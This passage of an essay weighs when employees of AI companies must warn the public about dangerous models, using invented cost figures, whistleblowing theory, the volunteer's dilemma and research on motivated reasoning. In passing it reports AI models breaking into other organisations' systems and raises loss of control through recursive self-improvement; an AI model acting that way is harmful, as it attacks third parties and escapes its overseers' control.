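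Even for her the argument needs a limit, because otherwise a company could cancel its employees' duty to warn by paying them more. With a multiplier of 10, an employee with $100,000 in savings and no prospect of a comparable job is excused in the chatbot case once her unvested grant passes about $172,000, so an AI company could excuse all its junior staff by making larger grants. The part of the grant that exceeds both what she has earned so far and what her work would fetch elsewhere should therefore count for much less than the rest.

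In the chatbot case, the newcomer can reasonably refuse to warn the public if she had little to do with building the product and would have trouble finding similar work, but not if she helped to train it and rivals would hire her. In the extinction case, if the evidence is good, the size of the grant doesn't justify her refusing, because 91 points are negligible next to 400,000. The veteran can't reasonably refuse in either case, and if he has spent years building the chatbot, his refusal is even harder to justify.

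The visa holder also helped to build the systems and was paid for it, so he can owe more than a stranger does. His daughter has lived on his salary, but she did not train a model or accept a role. If helping to build the chatbot makes his duty five times as strong, the weight of his own lost shares should fall to 6.1 points, while the weight of his family's risk should stay at 20. The total is then about 26 points, more than the 10 points of harm he would prevent, so he may leave the public warning in the chatbot case to somebody else.

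## The chance that a warning helps, and less costly ways to give one

In the chatbot case, the visa holder may leave the public warning to somebody else only because it has a 2% chance of working. At 6%, it would prevent 30 points of harm on average, more than the 26 points his losses count for, so he would have to give it. Employees have to estimate this chance themselves, and it depends heavily on how they give the warning.

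### De George's conditions

Richard De George, whose theory of whistleblowing Davis rejected, made the chance of success part of the duty. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students, lists his five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
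3. She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or as many of them as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has evidence, or can get it, that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good grounds for thinking that going public will probably prevent the harm, and that the price of doing so is reasonable overall.

In De George's scheme, an employee who meets the first three conditions may go public, and one who also meets the last two must. Later writers often arrange the list differently. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, puts evidence among the conditions for permission, and Ethics Sage puts all five there. Requiring evidence for permission would mean that Jacob Coxon did wrong by making his fears public without documents to prove them, though he revealed no secrets and it is hard to see whom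 he wronged. Bouville quotes a textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger in which the conditions that permit whistleblowing also make it obligatory, which would mean that no whistleblower ever does more than she has to.

De George's own arrangement makes more sense. Without evidence, the company only has to deny the claim, and the employee loses her job for nothing. Asking for evidence also protects colleagues from a mistaken accusation. Success matters because the harm a warning might prevent is the main reason to ask her for a sacrifice at all. Western Carolina University tells students that the chance of succeeding must equal the risk, such as the risk of dismissal. Taken literally, that asks for the same odds whether one user is in danger or a million. It is better to bring in the size of the harm:

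chance of success needed = multiplier × expected loss ÷ harm at stake

In the chatbot case, 50 injuries at 10 points each put 500 points at stake. The table uses Scheffler's multiplier of 10 and the invented odds of dismissal from earlier, plus an invented 1% chance of dismissal for signing a letter with a thousand colleagues. It gives no extra weight to having helped build the chatbot.

| What the employee does | Chance of losing the job | Chance of success needed: veteran | Newcomer | Visa holder |
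|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a letter with 1,000 colleagues | 1% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Reports confidentially to the government | 10% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Criticises the company in public and tries to stay | 50% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Resigns in public | 100% | 0.9% | 6% | 10% |

If a public resignation has a 2% chance of getting the chatbot fixed, only the veteran is obliged to resign publicly. But the newcomer must send a confidential report if it has at least a 0.6% chance of getting the chatbot fixed, so she would be excused only if she thought that telling the officials was almost certain to fail.

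Under the success condition, people have less of a duty to warn a regulator that listens poorly, so a government could release its citizens from the duty by ignoring them. Nobody should have to ruin herself for nothing, but employees can rarely tell beforehand that a warning is pointless. Even a warning that nobody heeds this year leaves a dated record, so after an accident the company can no longer claim that nobody knew.

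### When the danger is a forecast

A test record can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but nobody can show in the same way that AI will kill people by 2036. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. A reasonable, impartial observer could read every document he has and still estimate 1%.

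Demanding proof that the harm will happen would be too strict. An engineer who finds that a dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing this decade needs only evidence that the risk is high enough to act on before she warns the town below. She can get that evidence from records of other dams, but there are no records of AI systems much smarter than people. An AI employee's estimate of the chance of harm therefore deserves less trust than the dam engineer's, and less than the facts the employee has seen firsthand.

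In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. An employee who gives only her own probability may therefore tell the public little that it couldn't have read four years earlier. She can add more by describing her company. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. A journalist can ask other employees whether those claims are true.

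The success condition is harder to apply to a forecast. A warning about a chatbot works if the company fixes it, but a warning about the next decade works only through later decisions by voters, officials and rival companies. Probably nobody will ever know which warning made a difference. If people have a duty to speak only when disclosure would "probably" prevent the harm, no forecast could oblige anyone to speak, however good the evidence, and that can't be right for a danger this large. Comparing expected harm with expected loss avoids the problem, but the speaker has to guess the chance of success. It seems fair to ask someone for a signature or a public post based on a guess, but it is much harder to justify asking them to give up $2 million.

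### The cheapest way that would work

A passer-by who can save a drowning man by throwing a rope doesn't have to swim out to him. Likewise, an employee can make a confidential report instead of resigning publicly, but only if the report would work as well.

The harm to other people matters too. Novakovic points out that a whistleblower usually breaks a promise of confidentiality, and that colleagues may lose their jobs because of what she reveals. Even if she is justified, she may owe them an apology or compensation. Giving only the test results to the right official does less of this harm than leaking to a newspaper.

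| Way to warn | Likely cost to the employee | Most useful when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Low, but not zero | Managers don't know about the danger | Managers know and want the release |
| Report to a regulator | Low if it stays confidential | The agency can test the claim and stop the release | The agency is slow or has no power |
| Anonymous channel | Very low if many people saw the evidence | Documents prove the point without a witness | Somebody has to question the source |
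| Joint letter | Very low if many sign | The problem affects the whole industry | The wording is too general to act on |
| Public statement by current staff | Moderate to high | Outsiders doubt what others have said | The company can dismiss the speaker cheaply |
| Public resignation | Highest | Nothing else has worked | The press loses interest |

Internal reports work more often than press coverage suggests, because the successful ones rarely reach the press. But some internal channels are badly designed. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, the company commissioned an investigation, which found that his conduct did not require his removal. According to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators.

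Talking to an outside assessor may put an employee's job at risk even when the company itself invited the assessor. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, was its main technical contact with METR when the nonprofit examined the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his safety warnings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement in which OpenAI denies ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An employee in a similar role can't tell who is right, but she can ask for written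 confirmation of what she may tell the assessor.

Employees may also not use a channel that exists. *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (Ames and Jamal, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm that set up an anonymous system with several ways to report, legal protections and executive support. Eighteen months later hardly anyone had used it, and an audit had found misconduct that staff should have flagged much earlier. At an AI company, anonymity also gives little protection when only five people saw the test being reported.

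Trying options that require less sacrifice first, as De George asks, can take years. Jeff Morris found that financial planners at Commonwealth Bank of Australia were giving elderly and vulnerable customers harmful advice. According to Novakovic, he spent five years trying to get the bank and the financial regulator to act, and went to the press in 2013. The bank then fired the planners, and the scandal led to a national inquiry. Morris lost his job and his family and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Customers presumably went on losing money during the five years before he went to the press.

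An AI employee whose company plans to release a dangerous model on Monday can't wait five years. When she sends a report, she should decide how long she will wait for an answer. De George allows for this, since he requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger.

### Signing with a thousand colleagues

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They were mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. Days earlier, the public had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

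According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so their staff risked very little by signing and could show lawmakers that far more than a few dissidents were worried.

They achieved this breadth by keeping the wording vague. Fortune (2026) called it careful and slightly vague, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories were calling for neither a stop nor a pause. They also accused no company of anything. A new employee who had seen her company misreport a model's test results could sign in good conscience, but her signature would not help the people at risk from that model.

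The Next Web reports three objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories who ran the companies "could just stop". Others suspected that the big labs wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Sinofsky's point is strong against Amodei but much weaker against a junior engineer, who can't stop a company alone. Even a chief executive can reply that his rivals would carry on. For that reason, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs to players who would all be better off if everyone slowed down but are afraid to go first.

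A joint letter is much more forceful when the signatories threaten to act. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Altman, and many threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The staff used their power to reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee him, so the episode doesn't show that staff power makes a company safer. But it does show how quickly a company can give in when nearly all its employees might leave.

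### Speaking up without resigning

When Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger and Marks publicly backed some of his claims while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that companies keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers still have no reliable way to align them. Neither man is known to have lost anything for speaking out.

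Their support made Coxon easier to believe. Suppose an outsider gives an insider's claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks an insider is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One insider raises the chance to 31%, and three who reached the same view independently raise it to 88%. Colleagues who share an office and read the same papers are not fully independent, so the true figure is below 88%. Still, a current employee can often help a colleague who has already spoken while giving up much less than that colleague did.

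Anthropic's tolerance may be limited. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, so Hubinger was hardly contradicting his employer. An employee who said the company had lied about a test would strain that tolerance much more.

### What happened afterwards

The day after "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, Axios reported. In the next few weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to the growing concern, but both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they might have paused without the letter. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

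After Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic was privately circulating a draft federal law in the same period. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that under the draft only the commerce secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have blocked states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. When critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about states, but when Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let states halt training. This is better evidence than either of the pauses that criticism works, because the critics objected to a specific text and the company promised to change it.

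Wiblin thinks staff objections influence companies because managers fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys, making it harder to keep and hire people. That is plausible in an industry that pays so much for talent. But he is campaigning for more such objections, and nobody has counted how many failed.

### Why everyone can stay silent

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which everybody in a group benefits if one person makes a sacrifice, and everybody loses if nobody does. He linked it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to each other.

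Suppose n insiders know of a danger. Preventing the harm is worth b to each of them, and speaking costs whoever does it c, which is less than b. An insider who speaks ends up with b − c. One who stays silent gets the full b unless everyone else is silent too. If each stays silent with probability s, the others are all silent with probability s^(n−1). The game settles where speaking and silence are equally attractive:

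b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1))

This gives s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay silent is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows the results when the loss from speaking is half the benefit.

| Number of insiders | Chance that each speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 40 | 2% | 49% |

Extra witnesses make silence more likely, because each relies more on the others. The earlier estimate of a 13% chance of silence among forty colleagues assumed that each had a 5% chance of speaking however many others knew. The size of the speaker's loss matters far more than the number of insiders. If ten people know, reducing that loss to a tenth of the benefit cuts the chance of silence from 46% to 8%. Safer channels therefore reduce the loss to whoever speaks and make it more likely that somebody does.

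People follow the formula only loosely. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. The formula also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteers, but they did not. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, tested groups of 3 to about 100 people. The chance that a person volunteered did not fall steadily with group size, and a higher cost discouraged people only in the smallest groups.

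Whistleblowers also differ from the players in these games, who themselves gain when somebody volunteers. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which one player divides a pot of money and only some of the others know its size. If the pot is small, a fair offer looks mean, so the insiders gain by telling the outsiders, who might otherwise reject it. If the pot is large, telling them helps only the outsiders. The working paper version reports that insiders often left the job to others when they had no money to gain, but not when they did. AI insiders are nearly always in the second position, since a warning mostly protects strangers.

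Colleagues can talk to each other, which people in a laboratory game usually can't. Ten engineers who meet for lunch can agree that the veteran among them will speak and the rest will confirm what he says. They can also sign a letter on condition that nobody publishes it until thirty people have signed, so that nobody has to go public alone.

### When nobody else has spoken

If an employee is sure the danger is real, her colleagues' silence increases what she owes, though she may feel that she owes no more than they do. With forty insiders who each have a 5% chance of speaking, there is about a 14% chance that the other 39 all stay silent and hers is the only warning. If nobody has spoken by Sunday night and the release is on Monday, hers will almost certainly be the only one. Her warning could then do about seven times as much good as she might have expected at the start, and her loss is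 the same. Murphy's fair-share principle would still excuse her, but it has the problems described earlier.

Silence can also be evidence that she has misread the result. The thirty-nine people who saw it may have known that a later fix had dealt with it. She can ask a few of them, and a reply like "We patched that in March" would be reassuring. If they had only assumed that the safety team had reported it, she would still have reason to act.

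A former Google DeepMind research scientist has described trying to get Google to insist on binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts for any lawful use. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition within a day or two. He emailed three chief executives in the Google group, and none replied. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for oversight. DeepMind's chief executive asked senior policy staff to evaluate it, but they stopped answering. A nonprofit led by well-known AI scientists promised to poll its members on a related question and never did. Google's chief scientist met him for lunch and publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Several senior colleagues had signalled that they would take a stand if the chief scientist did so first.

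Google signed the contract in April, with wording on weapons and surveillance that he considers non-binding. He resigned, and knew of only one other person who left over the contract. He infers from the weak terms that the chief scientist never threatened to leave, but he can't know that, and the account gives only his side. The episode still fits the volunteer's dilemma quite well, since hundreds of people took steps that required little sacrifice and almost nobody made a large one.

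The acts that required little sacrifice may have had some effect. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures on the court brief added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on the company. He had a practical reason to count on one very senior person instead of a group, since Google could offer a few members of a group large bonuses to stay, and the rest would lose their nerve.

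### Resigning anyway

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case where two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. It seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than only one, but surely no decent morality would discourage you from saving a child. Horton called this the all or nothing problem.

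His solution is that if you are willing to give up your arms, losing them doesn't excuse you from saving both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two problems for this solution. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires, and it seems to ask less of a scrooge who would never consider the sacrifice than of someone who would.

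Pummer answers that you ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may still save one. He supports this with a case in which pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and also another child's foot. Pressing either button kills you. Pressing the first is wrong, since you could save the foot as well without any further sacrifice. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't save the foot that he must let the hundred die.

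An employee who is resigning anyway is in a similar position, because she has already lost her unvested shares. Suppose the newcomer expects to earn another $3 million elsewhere, and a public warning has a 60% chance of cutting that to $1 million. If she would otherwise keep her job, she loses 1.12 points on average by warning the public in the chatbot case, counting the lost shares. Multiplied by 10, that is 11.2 points, slightly more than the 10 points of harm she would prevent, so she may stay silent. If she has already decided to leave, only the harm to her career counts, which is 6.2 points after multiplying by 10, so she has to warn the public.

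The visa holder's case is closer. The extra risk to his family if he leaves after a public quarrel adds 5 points, bringing his total to 11.2, so he may leave quietly. If he helped build the chatbot and his duty is five times as strong, his career counts for only 1.2, his total falls to 6.2, and he has to speak. Leaving quietly can be acceptable, but an employee needs a reason other than the shares.

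Pummer also considers cases with more options. Suppose you could save one, two or three children for the same sacrifice, or save none. You ought to save all three or none, but if you won't save three, you ought to save two or none. Similarly, if the newcomer is going to resign but won't speak in public, she should at least send the regulator a confidential report when she leaves. If she won't do that either, nobody should tell her to keep the job, since leaving in silence is clearly better than working on a release she knows to be unsafe.

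### Staying to keep some influence

Someone may answer that an employee shouldn't resign or speak out, because she can do more good from inside. A safety researcher who leaves can no longer object internally to the next release. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has defended staying on these grounds. After failing to win legal independence from Google, he decided it was better to build trust and take part in the discussion when a safety issue came up.

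This is a good reason not to resign, but it is a reason to stay silent only if speaking out would make her lose her job or her managers' trust. Hubinger and Marks spoke in public and stayed in their jobs.

If a public warning would end an employee's influence at the lab, whether she should warn or stay depends on how likely each is to stop a dangerous release. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of stopping the current release. If she instead stays for three years and has a 5% chance each year of stopping an equally dangerous release, her chance of stopping at least one is about 14%, so staying is better. If she would object only half the time, that chance falls to about 7%, and warning now is better. Even if she stays, the company can end her influence by firing her or no longer inviting her to meetings.

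Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Transformer, he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time before he resigned in 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but he said the team struggled to get enough. Days after he left, the company shut the team down and spread its work across other groups. The shutdown could be evidence that he had little influence, or that his presence had kept the team going.

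The Google researcher uses the Pentagon contract to argue that insiders have little influence, since people with strong ethical commitments held senior posts and the contract still contained no binding limits. The terms might have been worse without them. In February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

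Cases like these can't show whether staying works, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. An employee can collect better evidence about her own influence. Before the next big decision, she can write down what she thinks the company will do if nobody objects, then object and see whether it does something else. If the company does what she predicted five times in a row, she probably has very little influence to protect. She can also check whether she ever uses her influence. The Google researcher points out that saving influence for later may explain why someone refuses to make a public statement that requires sacrifice, but not why they refuse a private introduction that requires none.

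A company could make it easier to tell whether internal safety objections change decisions by keeping a record of the objections, what managers decided and why, and letting an outside assessor read it. Until then, an employee who says she is staying for influence should be able to name a decision she expects to change and a date by which she will know whether it has.

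## How money at stake affects an employee's judgment

An employee who stays at an AI company to keep her influence there has to estimate how dangerous its models are, whether a warning would work and how much she would lose by giving one. She makes these estimates while holding shares that would fall if the public heard alarming ones. Money can stop her from saying what she knows, but it can also change what she believes, so that she stays quiet without feeling that she is doing anything wrong.

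### How a convenient belief forms

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests while believing one has weighed the evidence fairly. It differs from lying because the person believes what she says. Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't help an employee in this position, because she doesn't think she has anything to report.

Money at stake might first affect what an employee reads. For example, a test might suggest that a model can plan cyberattacks, and a colleague's memo might argue that the test had design flaws. She studies the memo, which may be entirely correct, but never opens the transcripts of the test.

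People also demand more proof of bad news than of good. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to check for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Those who were told that an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result than those who were told it meant good news, and more of them repeated the test.

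At a lab, that habit could do a lot of damage. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, so an engineer who runs it once misses the danger 20% of the time. Another engineer accepts any clean result but reruns the test up to twice after an alarming one. If the runs are independent, he misses the danger 49% of the time. He may have a decent reason for each rerun, such as a suspected bug.

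### Two readings of one accident

The best-known evidence that a stake changes people's beliefs comes from mock lawsuits described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). Two students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One plays the motorcyclist, who is suing for $100,000, and the other plays the driver. Each predicts how much a judge who read the same pages awarded, and earns a small reward for getting close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the earlier experiments, plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice the defendants', despite the reward for accuracy.

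*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture slides, describes a version of the experiment in which some players learned which side they were on only after reading the papers and making their predictions. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to distort a fair estimate afterwards. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes from this line of work that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. An AI lab employee is like the players who knew their side first, because the company grants her shares before it shows her any test results.

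The students played for a few dollars or for points towards a grade, so the experiments can't show how much $2 million would bias an engineer's judgment. Experience may not protect her, since the same researchers found the bias in seasoned negotiators and trial lawyers. In one way she is worse off than the students, because each of them faced an opponent with the opposite interest, while her colleagues hold the same shares as she does.

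The researchers also studied pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side tended to pick comparison districts that supported its own case. An AI lab employee can do the same by comparing her company's safety work with that of its most careless rival.

If the truth lay midway between the plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions, each side's prediction was off by about a third. An error that size matters most when someone's estimate is near a threshold. On the invented figures used earlier, the newcomer has to resign publicly over the chatbot if resigning has at least a 6% chance of getting it fixed. If she estimates 5% and that is a third too low, the true chance is 7.5%, and she is wrong to stay silent.

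She also makes several guesses, and they can all be wrong in the same direction. If she puts the harm and the chance of success each a third too low and her own loss a third too high, the case for speaking looks only a third as strong as it is.

### Convenient views about morality

Having money at stake can also affect what people think they owe. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which people worked in pairs and each stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenter credited one person with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and everyone knew the rates were arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the joint credit and kept 59% on average.

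The same people then divided money between two strangers in the same positions. They had nothing to gain, so selfishness would not explain a bias, yet 39% of those whose choices fitted the theory still favoured the stranger with the higher rate. People who had only divided money between strangers split it evenly. The first group had apparently convinced themselves that the person with the higher rate deserved more, though Spiekermann notes that they may instead have identified with the better-paid stranger.

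In an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, one player chose how to split $10 with another. The first player could offer an equal split, keep $8 or let a coin toss decide between those splits. Of the players making offers, 81% thought the coin toss was fair, compared with 51% of those receiving them.

An AI employee who wants to keep quiet can find several moral theories to justify it. The veteran, who has $3 million in unvested shares to lose, may find Liam Murphy's fair-share principle unusually convincing because it requires almost nothing of him. His interest doesn't make the principle false, but he can test his judgment by asking whether he would accept the same reasons from a drug company engineer who kept quiet about the dangers of a pill the veteran's own daughter takes.

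### Choosing not to look

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, tested whether people prefer not to know that their choices hurt someone. According to Spiekermann, a player in the plain version could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. 74% of players took the $5.

In another version, players knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's, and there was an even chance that taking the $6 was also better for the stranger. They could find out with one free click. But 44% of players didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Of the players who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25% took it. Many people who behave fairly when they know the facts will avoid learning them if they can.

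*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found nearly the same rate across 14 studies, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, chose not to look. But the rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and some studies, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

Not all of this ignorance is selfish. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports that 22.5% of participants avoided the information when their own money was at stake, 20.4% when the choice affected only other people, and 13.5% when there was nothing to trade off. Some people probably avoid the information because they dislike hard choices or aren't paying attention.

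These findings fit an engineer on another team who hears that safety test results were bad and doesn't ask to see them. We can learn little from them about safety testers, whose job is to look. If the engineer looks, the company may record that she opened the file, and what she learns may give her a duty she doesn't want. Spiekermann suggests that some players thought they had to be fair only when they were certain of the effect of their choice. An employee who likewise believes she must give a warning only if she has convincing evidence has a reason not to collect any.

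In an experiment by Grossman, far fewer players stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look at the facts, and fewer still when the game showed them the facts unless they declined. An AI company could similarly send test results to everyone who worked on a model, so that nobody has to ask for bad news.

### People whose job is to judge

Auditors are the closest older parallel to AI safety testers, because their income depends on the companies whose accounts they check. In a 2006 theoretical paper about the accounting industry, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that conflicts of interest mostly corrupt auditors gradually and without their noticing, a process they called moral seduction. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman later ran experiments in which people's private estimates leaned towards the side they were working for, even when they were paid to be accurate.

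*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger for firms that might check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. Reviewers want to keep large clients, though they also have reputations to protect. An in-house safety tester faces more financial pressure. An accounting firm can survive losing one client out of a hundred, but the tester has one employer, which pays her partly in its own shares.

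Employees may also hold back when reviewers interview them. Homewood and colleagues say that employees may fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change or want to keep their high pay. They cite research finding that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and note that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. It is reasonable to apply that research to AI labs, but the research doesn't show how large the effect is there.

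A shared reward also affects how colleagues treat each other. Colleagues have little reason to protect a salesman's commission, because it benefits only him. But when a release raises the value of everyone's shares, an engineer who reports a problem may cost her colleagues money. If she and others keep their doubts to themselves, each can take the others' silence as a sign that the model is safe. Spiekermann notes that people find biased beliefs much easier to hold when their peers share them.

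### Stock options and silence

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for the effect of equity at real companies. According to Posner (2016), who summarised the study for a legal blog, it covered 784 shareholder class actions at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. While companies were misreporting their finances, they granted ordinary employees options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. The misreporting companies' average was 2.17% before the misreporting and fell to 1.67% after its discovery.

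The companies that had a whistleblower had been less generous.

| Misreporting companies | Options granted to ordinary staff during the misreporting | Options that staff held in total |
|---|---|---|
| An employee blew the whistle | 1.37% of shares | 3.47% of shares |
| No employee did | 2.44% of shares | 6.14% of shares |

Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to keep quiet, but they admit their evidence is circumstantial because they couldn't observe anyone's motives. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published reply, finds the evidence puzzling in several respects and calls for more research to rule out other explanations. For instance, a company with contented staff might both grant more options and receive fewer complaints. The figures also don't distinguish employees who knew about the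 fraud and kept quiet from those who had persuaded themselves that the accounts were fine.

*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises a study suggesting that monitors pay more attention to a company's financial reporting when ordinary staff receive substantial equity.

In theory, shares could even encourage employees to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that a company's long-term value depends partly on stopping abuses before they grow, so its owners should want to hear about them early. But shares give an AI employee this reason to speak only if the harm would lower the share price before she can sell. Fifty injuries from a medical chatbot would barely affect the share price of a company worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe in 2035 would come long after most of today's employees could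 have sold.

The incentive in the study doesn't depend on why the company granted the options. AI companies grant equity mainly to compete for staff, and their employees are not known to be concealing a fraud. But an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares has the same reason to hope that a bad test result is a mistake, even if nobody meant to buy her silence.

### When alarm is the convenient belief

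People who warn the public can also have a stake in being right. Someone who has resigned and lost $2 million would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated a dull discussion more highly than women who got in easily. An employee's beliefs before she resigned are therefore better evidence than what she says a year later, when she has a sacrifice to justify.

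Critics may also have money or a career to protect. Jacob Coxon, for example, held shares in its rival OpenAI when he criticised Anthropic. Others may earn a living from speeches, books or a nonprofit whose donors expect alarming news. These stakes are usually much smaller than those of staff who remain at the labs, but a critic whose whole income depends on AI seeming dangerous has a reason to overlook good news.

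Alarm can also spread through a group faster than evidence does. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation posts, which drew more than 100 million views, with similar posts by people who had left earlier. Jan Leike's posts in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks growing public hostility to data centres had prepared the audience for Coxon.

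He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so a warning's view count is not evidence for or against it.

Well-informed colleagues can mislead each other too. Suppose forty of them start out undecided, each has a private reading of a test that is right 70% of the time, and they announce their views in turn. If the first two agree, the third should go along even if his own reading differs, because two readings outweigh one. Everyone after him should do the same. In 9% of cases the first two are both wrong, and all forty announce the same mistake. If they had written down their views before anyone spoke, a wrong majority would have been very rare.

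The software engineer Bryan Cantrill responded to Coxon's posts by warning against causing panic. In extracts that the programmer Simon Willison published on his blog in September 2026, Cantrill recalls frightening less technical friends without good reason when he was young. He argues that experts "implicitly hold the public's trust" and must be especially careful when raising an alarm. He complains that Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how either would happen, and that Coxon is not an expert in either.

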